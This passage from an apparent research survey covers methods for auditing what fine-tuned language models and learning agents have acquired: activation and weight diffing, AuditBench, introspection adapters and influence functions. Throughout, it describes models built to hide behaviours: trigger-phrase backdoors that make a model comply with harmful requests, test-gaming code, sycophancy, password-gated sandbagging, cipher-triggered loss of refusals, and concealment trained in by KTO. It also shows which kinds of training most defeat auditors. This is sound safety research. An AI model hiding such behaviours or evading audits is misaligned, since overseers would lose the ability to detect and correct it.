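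The texts also kept mentioning a Dr Elena Rodriguez, who was a baking researcher in one model's texts and the chair of a drug committee in another's. Nobody had meant to teach the models about her, but the language model that wrote the training documents had reused her as a fictional expert, and in four of the five sets she appeared in 25 to 56% of documents. A comparison can therefore reveal accidental features of the training data, which an auditor might mistake for what the training was meant to teach.

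### Comparing internal activations

A network's activations are the lists of numbers that its layers compute for each token. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the base and trained models on 10,000 random web texts. For the first five tokens of each text, they subtracted the base model's activations at a middle layer from the trained model's, then averaged the differences at each position across the texts.

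Averaging the differences across texts removes whatever depends on the particular text. If the differences on three texts are (1.0, 0.3), (1.2, −0.4) and (0.8, 0.1), the average is (1.0, 0). The 1.0 is a constant shift that training added to every text, even those unrelated to what the model was trained to learn.

The researchers turn this average into words in two ways. A tool called Patchscope inserts it into a prompt of repeated words and records which word the model predicts next. They also add the average to the model's activations while it answers ordinary questions, which pushes its answers towards the training material. One model had learned to prefer cats from training only on sequences of numbers. Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" for this model, and when the researchers added the average and asked for a joke about a barista, it wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

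To measure how useful this is, Minder and colleagues gave the results to GPT-5 and asked it what each of 33 models had learned. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned to give bad advice, six to hide a secret word, and one was the cat model. Another language model marked the answers from 1 to 5, where 2 usually meant that the subject was roughly correct.

| What GPT-5 had | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
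|---|---|---|
| Activation results, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation results and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation results, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

Activations were therefore much more informative than answers, but they mostly revealed the subject, not the details. In a later comparison by Brzozowski and colleagues on the 20 false-fact models, activation differences scored an average of 2.42, well below the scores from Brzozowski and colleagues' own method, which needs less access.

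The constant shift appears to be a form of overfitting. When Minder and colleagues replaced the trained model's activations along that direction with the base model's, its predictions got worse on the training documents but improved on ordinary text in two of the three models tested. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict them better by always favouring cake-related words, but this makes its predictions on other text somewhat worse.

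For the same reason, the method should fail when a lesson affects very few of the texts being averaged. If it changes the activations on only one text in a thousand, averaging divides its effect by a thousand. A habit that applies only on a refund page could have almost no effect on the average over random web pages.

### Comparing weights

An auditor with both sets of weights can subtract them without choosing any text. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, apply singular value decomposition to the difference in each of two matrices per layer:

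W_trained − W_base = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

As with an adapter, each term pairs an input direction vᵢ with an output direction uᵢ, and σᵢ is the term's strength. They keep the 20 strongest terms in each matrix, or 40 per layer.

A direction is a list of numbers, so the auditor still needs text to interpret it. Zhong and Raghunathan run the model on a large collection of ordinary conversations, measure how closely each token's activation aligns with each direction on a scale from −1 to 1, and record the lowest and highest values for each direction. If the range for a direction is −0.1 to 0.3 and a new message reaches 0.7, the program flags the message.

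The false-alarm rate falls as the collection grows. If the messages come from the same source in random order, the newest of n messages has a 1/n chance of setting a new high on a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls below 1% only after about 256,000 messages.

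The researchers tested the method on backdoors, where a secret phrase makes a model comply with harmful requests. In eight of nine set-ups, the program flagged at least 93% of the responses to messages containing the phrase, with a false alarm rate below 1%. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were also common in the ordinary conversations. Its results varied more on models trained to forget a topic, where it flagged between 36% and 95% of questions about that topic.

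One of the backdoor set-ups used reinforcement learning, and the program flagged 99.8% of its triggered responses. This matters because Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning makes nearly full-rank changes, and 20 terms might capture very little of them. However, a deliberately planted backdoor may stand out more than an ordinary habit.

For an open-ended audit, Zhong and Raghunathan ran three released models on a million conversations and had GPT-5.1 describe the conversations with the most extreme values along each direction. Of the directions in Qwen 2.5, 2.3% concerned emoji, compared with 0.2% or less in the other two models. In a separate test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of answers where one would be suitable, compared with 26% and 6% for the others.

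However, the strongest directions don't fully account for the training. Political content made up about 2 to 4% of the sampled training data for OLMo, one of the three models, yet no direction in the model concerned politics. The researchers suggest that this data had not changed the model's behaviour much. The method also can't find a behaviour that never occurs in the conversations the auditor runs. An auditor might have the direction for a backdoor but be unable to recognise it without a message containing the trigger phrase. In a mixture-of-experts model, an auditor can also compare the routing, but this too requires suitable inputs.

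### AuditBench

Apart from the one with 52 beliefs and the six with a secret word, the models in these experiments did little to hide what they had learned. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder set of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model agrees with users who are wrong, another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another writes programs that pass the given tests without solving the problem.

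The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. Transcript distillation trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. Synthetic document fine-tuning used 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. They then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning used conversations with the confessions edited out. KTO also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and made the models more secretive. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of implanting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

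The auditor was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. It could talk to the model in every set-up, and in most it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. Each set-up had 16 runs per model.

| Tool in addition to conversation | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Completing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0 |
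| Writing the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2 |
| Continuing a supplied opening, with many generated prompts | 51.6 |
| Any of these three, with prompts from the investigator | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic testing program | 30.9 |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3 |

AuditBench tests how well an investigator finds hidden behaviour with only the trained model, as an auditor without a reference model would have to. None of these tools compares the model with its base version, so AuditBench doesn't test model diffing directly.

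### Why generated prompts helped

The three most successful tools used an auxiliary model, which wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and collected the target's responses. The same techniques did not help when the investigator had to write each prompt itself. The investigator never used raw text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could supply the opening of an answer, it often chose words that the target would probably have written anyway.

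Variety matters because many behaviours appear only in particular situations. One model gives nothing but praise to researchers at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. In ordinary conversation, the investigator rarely claimed to work at Anthropic. When the tool prompted the model to write the user's side of conversations, the model produced users who said they were from Anthropic. The investigator followed up this clue and found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs on the version trained on demonstrations and 15 of 16 on the version trained on documents.

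That training on demonstrations scored only the model's answers, but the model apparently also learned what its users were like. In the experiment by Barbero and colleagues, reinforcement learning also made training questions more probable. For an agent, this suggests asking the model to generate likely pages and requests as well as its own actions.

Part of the advantage may come from the number of responses alone. The limit of 25,000 tokens didn't include the output of tools, so a call that returned 100 responses used almost none of it. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test whether an investigator would do as well with the same number of less varied responses.

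More information could also hinder an investigation. Investigators that read Petri's transcripts asked the model about a third as many questions of their own. With the transcripts, they found the habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Steering towards honesty often made models admit to faults they didn't have, so the investigator followed false leads.

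Tools that examine a model's internals helped most on the models that were easiest to investigate. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and been trained to hide it by supervised fine-tuning. On models trained to hide their behaviour by KTO, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Sometimes a tool's output contained the right clue, but the investigator missed its meaning. For the model that cheats on programming tests, one tool returned features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

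The ranking of tools depends on how well each one is built. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) redesigned the honesty tool and found the hidden behaviour in about 83 to 91% of runs on the document-trained models. This matches raw text completion with generated prompts, which reached 83 to 87% on the same kind of model. The paper did not test the redesign on models trained on demonstrations. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains models to describe what they have learned and reports better overall results than AuditBench's original tools.

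### Why demonstrations were harder to audit than documents

Across all the tools, investigators succeeded in an average of 51.3% of runs on models that learned a behaviour from documents and were trained to hide it with supervised fine-tuning. The average was 22.2% on models that learned a behaviour from demonstrations and were trained to hide it with KTO. On this harder group, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

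Training on documents exposes a model to thousands of descriptions of its own behaviour. When given raw text to continue, the model may produce another such description, which the investigator only has to read. Training on demonstrations provides examples of the behaviour without describing it, so the investigator usually has to create the right situation, notice what the model does, and describe the pattern. Half of the demonstration training data was also ordinary conversations, which may have made the behaviour harder to notice.

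An agent that learns from its own bookings is more like the models trained on demonstrations, because its paths contain clicks and results but usually no sentence such as "this agent avoids Quick buy". Agents like TMEM, which turn their experience into questions and answers before training, are closer to the models trained on documents, so they may be easier to audit.

Some of the failures may be due to the models rather than the investigators, since a weak behaviour would be hard for any method to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Qwen3-14B. Only 7 showed their behaviour in more than half of their responses to suitable prompts and clearly more often than the untrained Qwen. However, the results above come from the Llama versions, which Sheshadri and colleagues found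 to show their behaviours more strongly than untrained Llama.

### From test models to agents that keep learning

Most of the test models learned one narrow subject from thousands of similar documents. Minder and colleagues warn that this makes the traces unusually clear. They found a weaker trace after training for a professional field, and little or no trace after the broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant.

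They also mixed ordinary web text into the training of three small models that learned false facts. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts to the 40,000 documents made the trace much weaker. With equal amounts of each, no investigator using activation differences averaged above 2 out of 5. Llama also learned the facts less well, but Qwen and Gemma largely kept them. Mixing therefore hid what the models had learned more than it weakened it, and a developer who mixes old examples into new training to prevent forgetting would unintentionally have the same effect.

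Other methods work better when the training data is mixed. Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with activation differences on a Qwen model trained on the cake documents and up to twice as much ordinary text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio, and an investigator scored higher using its results. The comparison covered one small model and one subject, and it turned activations into words with a simpler method, which Minder and colleagues had found less effective than Patchscope. Brzozowski and colleagues trained a model on four collections of reasoning problems at once and identified all four. Their results were strongest when the training answers had no written-out reasoning, but agents are often trained on trajectories that contain a lot of it.

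In these mixtures, one or a few subjects make up a large share of the training, whereas an agent such as Cursor's Composer learns from many users' unrelated tasks in each cycle. The closest test to Composer's situation used the model with 52 hidden beliefs, where a single pass of Diff Mining found clues to about a third of them. Even those 52 beliefs shared a theme, since all of them were about reward models.

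Many updates also blend together, as those from the LR and RL trips did in the maze, so comparing today's agent with the original model shows only their sum. If one month's training taught the ticket agent to avoid "Quick buy" and the next month's taught it to press the button again, the comparison might show nothing about the button.

Saved checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from different dates, would help with this. By comparing each copy with the next, an auditor could find what the model learned in the first month even though the second month's learning erased it. Each comparison would also cover less material, so it should be closer to the narrow training on which the methods work well. This expectation is reasonable but untested, since none of the studies above used a series of checkpoints from an agent that learned continually.

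Comparing versions a short interval apart can miss gradual changes. If every update raises the logit for some action by 0.01, the change between neighbouring versions is unlikely to stand out from the noise, but after 300 updates the logit has risen by 3, about as much as the logit for "cake" did. An auditor would therefore want to compare distant versions as well as neighbouring ones. However, a developer who produces a new version every five hours would accumulate about 1,750 a year and might keep only some of them.

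The right reference model may be unavailable. A company might publish only its latest version, or an outside auditor might have access only to that version. When Zhong and Raghunathan analysed trained weights without subtracting a base model's weights, detection ranged from perfect to little better than chance, depending on the model.

If the version of a model from just before the training in question is missing, an older version can sometimes be used instead. Minder and colleagues compared models that had learned false facts with versions from before chat training, so the differences also included all of the chat training. The trace of the false facts was weaker than in a comparison with the version from just before they were learned, but investigators identified the facts about as well. This worked for five sets of facts in two models. In each case the false facts were the last thing the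 model had learned, so the result doesn't show that an auditor could find something learned before a year of further training.

An auditor also has to choose the text more carefully for an agent. Ordinary web pages were enough to reveal the training about cakes, but the belief about colours in Spanish appeared only with multilingual text. An auditor of the ticket agent should run the comparison on booking, payment and refund pages, preferably taken from saved path records. If the developer has discarded those records, the auditor loses the best material for finding what the agent learned from them.

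### What a negative audit establishes

When an audit finds nothing, the value of that result depends on how often the same audit would have found a behaviour of the kind in question. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden behaviour, and that models without one always pass. If the audit would find such a behaviour 87% of the time, as text completion with generated prompts did on the easiest AuditBench models, a clean result lowers the suspicion to:

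(0.1 × 0.13) / (0.1 × 0.13 + 0.9) ≈ 1.4%

If the audit would find the behaviour only 22% of the time, the average on the hardest models, a clean result barely lowers the suspicion, from 10% to 8%. The same result is strong evidence in the other case, and the auditor of a real agent doesn't know which case applies.

AuditBench can't supply the whole calculation because it doesn't measure how often an investigator would wrongly report a hidden behaviour in a normal model. All of its 56 models have a hidden behaviour, and the investigator must always list ten guesses. Ten guesses also make success easier than in an audit that has to reach one conclusion.

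Repeating the audit helps less than it would if the runs were independent, because they tend to miss the same things. If each run had an independent 22% chance of success, ten runs would all miss the behaviour only about 8% of the time. With conversation alone, the investigator found the concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but the habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. A run with a different tool or on different pages is likely to add more than another run of the same kind.

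A model that hides its abilities is even harder to audit. Kocher and colleagues describe an earlier exercise in which auditors examined five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly. In a real audit, auditors should therefore record which versions they compared, which inputs they used, what access they had, and how often the same procedure found deliberately planted behaviours.

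If every weight in the agent's current model is identical to the one in the saved copy, an auditor can conclude, without needing a detection rate, that the model has learned nothing in its weights since the copy was saved. Any change in the agent's behaviour must then come from its notes, its instructions or the software around it. The auditor needs both copies to make this check.

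## Training a model to describe what it has learned

Model diffing gives the auditor tokens, directions or pairs of answers that still need interpreting. The auditor can instead ask the trained model what it has learned. Models sometimes answer correctly without help, but their answers to open questions usually miss the behaviour. Researchers have therefore trained adapters that make the answers more accurate.

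### What models report without help

Betley, Bao and colleagues showed in *Tell me about yourself* (2025) that a fine-tuned model can describe a tendency that its training data never stated. In one of their experiments, summarised in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they trained a model to make risky choices, then asked how it would describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries. It answered "Risk-seeking". Another model, trained on examples of insecure code, could state "The code I write is insecure", according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026).

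Models can sometimes describe what they have learned in numbers. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options using randomly generated weights for each attribute. A model choosing a flat, for example, might count size twice as heavily as price. The models could report these attribute weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices, so they weren't inferring them from examples in the context.

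*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeats three of Betley's experiments with smaller open models. The experiments covered risky choices, insecure code, and steering a conversation so that the other person would say a secret word. The researchers trained a rank-1 adapter on a single layer, then asked the model questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The answers matched the trained behaviour 100% of the time for risk, 85% for insecure code, and 66% and 56% for two secret words.

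The researchers then replaced the adapter with one fixed list of numbers added to the activations, and the models described themselves about as accurately as before. The lists for risk and insecure code had almost nothing in common, and using one in place of the other produced matching answers only 10 to 22% of the time. The models had therefore not gained a general ability to inspect themselves. A constant push towards risk might favour both risky choices and the word "risky", without a separate process of self-examination.

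These questions also name the subject, such as insecure code, which an auditor can do only if they already suspect it. An auditor with no suspicion has to ask something like "Do you have any unusual habits?" *Introspection Adapters* found that Qwen3 models described their trained behaviour in fewer than 10% of answers to such questions, and that larger models did no better than small ones.

### Diff Interpretation Tuning

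Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to give such descriptions. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, has four steps:

1. Choose thousands of labels, such as "Harry Potter" or "the NBA".
2. For each label, have a language model write conversations that show the matching behaviour, and fine-tune a copy of the base model on them.
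3. Attach the same trainable adapter to every copy, and train it to make each copy answer a fixed question with the right label.
4. Attach the finished adapter to a copy that it has never met, and ask the same question.

The third step minimises this loss:

L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | q; M + Δᵢ + A)

M is the base model's weights, Δᵢ is the weight difference of copy i, A is the adapter, q is the question and yᵢ is the correct label. Training changes only A. The question and the adapter are the same for every copy, so only Δᵢ can determine which label to give. Δᵢ changes the model's activations as the model processes the question, but the adapter never receives Δᵢ as a list of numbers. The adapter may simply learn to turn those changes in activations into words, though Goel and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

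Their first test used 4,760 copies, each with a different hidden topic. A copy mentioned its topic only if the user's message began with a code whose first three digits were correct. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on the other 100 with the question "What topic have you been trained on?" In the second test, each copy learned 100 news stories that expanded on one headline without stating it, and the adapter had to produce the headline. The researchers trained the adapter on 8,760 copies and again tested it on 100 others.

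A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, including those from using each adapter on the other kind of model.

| Adapter | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter worked very well on its own task and was almost useless on the other. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the narrow training data, since each adapter was trained on only one kind of behaviour and one question. Within its own task, an adapter still worked after some changes. The topic adapter scored 4.66 when an invisible character replaced the code as the trigger, and it also worked on adapters of higher rank.

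Goel and colleagues also trained a version to report the trigger, a three-digit code, instead of the topic, but it got none of 100 right on any of five base models. They compare the problem to reversing a cryptographic hash, which is easy to compute but extremely hard to undo. A model that has learned to recognise a code can't necessarily produce it. Similarly, an adapter might report that the ticket agent avoids "Quick buy" without revealing which page triggers this.

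### Introspection adapters

The method in *Introspection Adapters*, from April 2026, uses the same basic training with larger models and more varied behaviour. Its main experiments start from Llama 3.3 70B and draw on eight categories of fine-tuned model:

| Category | Models | Example of a behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
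| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors only when fixing spelling |
| Heuristics | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
| Benign roles | 100 | Acts as a safety-minded medical expert |
| Obscured harmful behaviour | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence, with unrelated quirks as distractions |
| Sandbagging | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only with a password |

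Each model's label is a first-person sentence, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead". The loss has the same form as before, but averages over about 100 differently worded questions for each model. The researchers also tried to remove shortcuts, for instance by rewriting answers that openly mentioned a heuristic and by mixing ordinary conversations into several categories.

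After this training, the adapter can give plausible but false descriptions, so the researchers set aside 10% of the models for a second stage. They attached the adapter to these models, collected its answers, and had a language model score each one from 1 to 10 for how well it matched the true behaviour. They then made pairs in which one answer scored at least 7 and the other scored at least two points lower. They also used the true description as a good answer and descriptions of unrelated behaviours as bad ones.

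Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then increases how likely the better answer in each pair is relative to the worse one. Adapters with this extra training gave correct descriptions more often, for new models from the training categories and for AuditBench. The researchers suggest that DPO works by suppressing invented behaviours, but this comparison did not count those.

The adapter seems to bring out information the model already contains. The researchers examined a Qwen3-14B model that had learned to add safety warnings to every sentence. Without the adapter, words about hazards and protective gear became prominent in the middle layers and faded before the output. With a small adapter, they stayed prominent to the last layer. Even adding a single fixed list of numbers at one layer made correct descriptions 2.38 times as common across the test models, much as in Bozoukov's experiments.

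### Two measures on AuditBench

On AuditBench's 56 models with hidden behaviours, an investigating agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best white-box tool (one that examines the model's internals). Sheshadri and colleagues had measured 58.0% for raw text completion with generated prompts, so the adapter's lead may be closer to one point than six.

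The researchers also asked the models a fixed set of direct questions with the adapter attached. For 50 of the 56 models (89%), at least one answer described the hidden behaviour correctly. This is much higher than the agent's 59% success rate because a single correct answer is enough for a model to count in full. The agent has to obtain a correct answer, recognise it among the false ones and include it in its guesses, and its success rate is an average over all runs.

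A model that describes its behaviour correctly in only 5% of answers would count among the 50. An agent that collects 20 answers from it has a 64% chance of getting at least one correct description (1 − 0.95²⁰), but most of the 20 will describe something else. The agent can also succeed without the adapter's help, by noticing the behaviour in conversation. According to the researchers' summary, the share of correct answers measures only true positives and doesn't show whether an auditor would find the behaviour in practice.

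The language model that marked the answers was also instructed to accept imprecise descriptions, such as "I have issues with response length" for a model that writes overly long answers. An auditor would know from that description to look at response length, but not whether the answers were too long or too short.

### Reports without the aim or the trigger

A harder test used the model that had learned 52 hidden beliefs about reward models and had also learned to exploit the biases those beliefs describe. Without the adapter, the model revealed 2 of the 52 beliefs over 100 questions. With the adapter, it revealed 16, although the adapter had learned to report only one behaviour per model. One of the 16 was a bias that the model had never trained on directly and had picked up by generalising. Diff Mining had found clues to a similar share of the beliefs, but the adapter's sentences take less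 guesswork to interpret.

The adapter's descriptions never mentioned the aim behind these biases, which was to get a high score from the reward model. An auditor could read that the model puts chocolate in recipes and still not know why. The omission may be partly due to the training labels, which describe single habits and never a purpose that connects several.

In another test, the researchers trained nine models to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher while behaving normally in plain text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 condensed 100 self-reports from each model into five guesses. In 57.8% of attempts, one of the guesses described the loss of refusals, and this happened at least once for seven of the nine models. The adapter again left out the trigger, never mentioning a cipher. In one successful attempt, the correct guess, that the model follows instructions without questioning their ethics,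 came second. The first guess was that the model plays down medical emergencies, which this adapter often reports about models that don't.

### Sandbagging and false reports

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. In an earlier UK AI Security Institute exercise, none of ten detection methods reliably identified two sandbagging models. With an introspection adapter attached, 33.0% of these models' answers claimed some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for similar AuditBench models that don't sandbag.

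This is weak evidence about any one model. If an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion, a single answer that claims sandbagging raises it to:

(0.1 × 0.330) / (0.1 × 0.330 + 0.9 × 0.158) ≈ 19%

Asking the same model 100 times provides less evidence than 100 independent tests would, as with repeated audits. The sandbagging models might also share some other feature with the adapter's training examples, such as their style of answering. The researchers mention this possibility, but they had no harmless Llama models to use as a control.

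The details of the reports were also usually wrong. A typical answer was that the model would get questions about current events wrong unless the user gave a password. The adapter's training examples had passwords, but neither of the two models behaved this way. The researchers therefore counted any claim of deliberate underperformance as a success.

Other results also show that the adapter's own training influences its reports. It tends to report behaviours from its training set when attached to models without any special behaviour. Including the benign roles in that set lowered the rate of correct reports of harmful AuditBench behaviours from 40.5% to 25.6%, possibly because it made the adapter more likely to give harmless answers. Chance variation between training runs may explain part of the drop.

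### Behaviour already in the base model

An introspection adapter learns to report how each fine-tuned copy of a base model differs from that base. To test whether it could also report behaviour already present in the base, the researchers used two AuditBench models as new bases, the one that praises Anthropic researchers and the one that cheats on programming tests. They fine-tuned copies of each and trained an adapter to report only what the copies had learned.

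Neither model had ever described its hidden behaviour when asked directly. The adapter described it in 22% and 26% of answers when the behaviour was new to the adapter's base, and in 8% and 10% when the base already had it. It is surprising that the lower figures weren't zero, because every copy in training had the behaviour and the correct label never mentioned it, so the training favoured leaving it out.

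This matters for an agent that keeps learning, because the developer has to choose one version as the base. An adapter built on the June version of the ticket agent should report a habit learned in July more readily than one learned in May. An adapter built on the original model would cover both months, but the later versions would differ from that model in many ways. None of these experiments followed an agent through months of updates.

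### Size, variety and memorised models

Larger models described new behaviours more accurately. After training on the same five categories, the share of correct descriptions for new behaviours from those categories rose from 37.7% for Qwen3-0.6B to 77.3% for Qwen3-14B. Training on more categories also helped, but mostly with new behaviours of familiar kinds, where Qwen3-14B's score rose from 20.5% with one category to 64.4% with seven. On AuditBench, its score rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then stopped improving.

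Part of the problem is that the adapter can memorise its training models. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) trained an adapter on 520 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B. Within 300 steps, the adapter had been trained on each version about 18 times and its loss was below 0.01, which corresponds to a probability of about 99% for each token of the correct description. Its results on AuditBench peaked at about that point and then slipped.

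Their remedy creates extra training models by averaging the weights of two existing ones:

θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

The averaged model usually shows some of both behaviours, so the adapter learns to combine them in its description. When 75% of the training examples were averages, correct reports on AuditBench rose by 4.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 31%, which implies a rise from about 15% to 20%. Boëlle and colleagues expect models trained by reinforcement learning, such as an agent that learns from scored attempts, to remain difficult because the adapter's examples all come from supervised fine-tuning.

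Most of these tests also used behaviours that researchers had planted. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) instead studied 213 adapters that people had published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The researchers measured how each one changed the base model's response to harmful requests, often as an unplanned side effect. They trained introspection adapters to report whether the model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category, such as fraud. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

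| Method | Qwen3-14B, new models | Qwen3-14B, new models and categories | Gemma3-12B, new models | Gemma3-12B, new models and categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest training answer | 64.6 | 48.4 | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| Asking the model directly | 12.9 | 22.3 | 29.4 | 31.8 |
| Classifier reading internal states | 66.4 | 45.0 | 50.9 | 47.1 |
| Standard introspection adapter | 71.6 | 47.0 | 52.7 | 43.6 |
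| Delta-aware adapter | 72.6 | 56.3 | 60.6 | 51.9 |

The standard adapter was more accurate than a constant answer only for Qwen on familiar categories. A constant answer can score well on accuracy without ever identifying the rarer outcomes, and the adapters did better on a measure that gives each outcome equal weight. Only about a tenth of the 213 models were in the test group, so small differences mean little.

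Yoshida and colleagues designed a delta-aware adapter that receives the output of the original weights and the contribution of the fine-tuning as separate inputs at each layer. A standard adapter receives only the layer's input. The delta-aware adapter requires the fine-tuning to be stored in a separate adapter, so a developer who has merged the agent's lessons into its weights couldn't use it in its current form.

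### Testing a self-description

A self-description should be treated as a hypothesis about what the model will do. Suppose the ticket agent, with an introspection adapter attached, reports that it avoids "Quick buy". The auditor should detach the adapter, because it also changes the model's behaviour, and run the agent and its base model on the same booking pages. If the base model presses the button with a probability of 0.6 and the agent with a probability of 0.05, the report was right about those pages. The auditor should also try other sites and pages where the button works, because the report may leave out conditions that the habit depends on. If the two models behave alike on every page tested, either the report is false or the pages lacked the habit's trigger.

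An auditor with many reports to check can attach the same adapter to the base model and to unrelated fine-tuned models. A claim the adapter makes about all of them, like the one about medical emergencies, deserves less attention than a claim it makes only about this agent. The auditor can also ask about one suspected habit at a time. An adapter also trained on yes-or-no questions was over 90% accurate at judging whether a model had a given behaviour, although the behaviours tested resembled those in its training data. If the agent reports nothing, the auditor learns little, because the adapter missed 36 of the 52 reward-model biases.

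The adapter has no stored history and can use only the question and the current weights, so two agents with identical weights give the same answers with the same probabilities, even if their experiences differed. The two maze agents took different trips but ended with identical tables. If they had been networks with identical weights, the adapter couldn't have told them apart. When the ticket agent says that it avoids "Quick buy" because the button failed on 3 March, the auditor can test the habit by running the agent, but needs a record of that booking to check the date and the reason.

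## Tracing a behaviour to its source and removing it

A record of the booking on 3 March can show that "Quick buy" failed that day, but not that the ticket agent learned to avoid the button from this failure, because it may have learned to do so from other bookings. Whether the habit came from this booking depends on whether the agent would still have it if it had been trained without that experience.

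### Retraining without the experience

The most direct test is to train the model again from the same starting weights, with the same settings and the same data except for that booking. If the original agent presses "Quick buy" with a probability of 0.05 and the retrained agent with a probability of 0.6, the booking made the difference. If both agents avoid the button, the booking wasn't necessary, but it may still have contributed. If 40 bookings ended in the same error, for example, leaving out any one might change nothing, even though leaving out all 40 would remove the habit. An auditor can't test every possible group, because even 20 bookings form more than a million groups.

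How often a model shows a learned behaviour also depends on chance. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) trained a small language model three times with the same settings but different random seeds. A habit planted during training appeared in 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts. An auditor who compares one original model with one retrained without some of the data could mistake this variation for the effect of removing that data.

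An agent is harder to audit because it produces its own training data. Without the lesson of 3 March, it would have acted differently on 4 March and left different path records. The auditor can retrain on the saved later records, which isolates the direct effect of the booking. Having the retrained agent make new attempts also captures the indirect effects, but takes more compute.

### Influence functions

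Retraining a large model once for every booking would cost far too much. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model. The idea comes from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, z′ is an example of the behaviour to explain, and L is the loss on one example. The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the loss on z changes with the weights. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the final weights. Multiplying ∇L(z) by the inverse, H⁻¹, converts it into a shift in the weights, which is larger in directions where the average loss is nearly flat. Multiplying by ∇L(z′) then gives the effect of that shift on the loss on z′. Divided by the number of training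 examples, the score estimates how much the loss on z′ would rise if z had been left out of training.

For example, suppose a model has one weight, w, and three training targets, 1, 3 and 2, and the loss for a target t is ½(w − t)². The average loss is lowest at w = 2, where H is 1 and the gradient for the target 3 is 2 − 3 = −1. Dividing by the three examples, the formula predicts that leaving out this target would move w by −1/3, to 1.67. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5. The predicted shift is in the right direction but only two-thirds of the true size, because removing one of three examples is a large change. With 1,000 examples, the prediction would be within 0.1% of the true shift.

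The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there. Neural networks usually meet neither condition, because developers stop training before it converges and the loss is flat or curves downwards in some directions. This curvature means that H may have no usable inverse. Standard corrections make the calculation possible, but the result is no longer quite an estimate of what retraining would produce. The scores can also miss redundant examples, such as the 40 failed bookings. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) notes this problem, and checked its scores by retraining 270 small models with different groups of sentences removed.

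The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Grosse and colleagues first made this practical for large language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), using an approximation called EK-FAC. They found that the influence scores reflected surface features of the text more than its meaning.

### Testing the estimates

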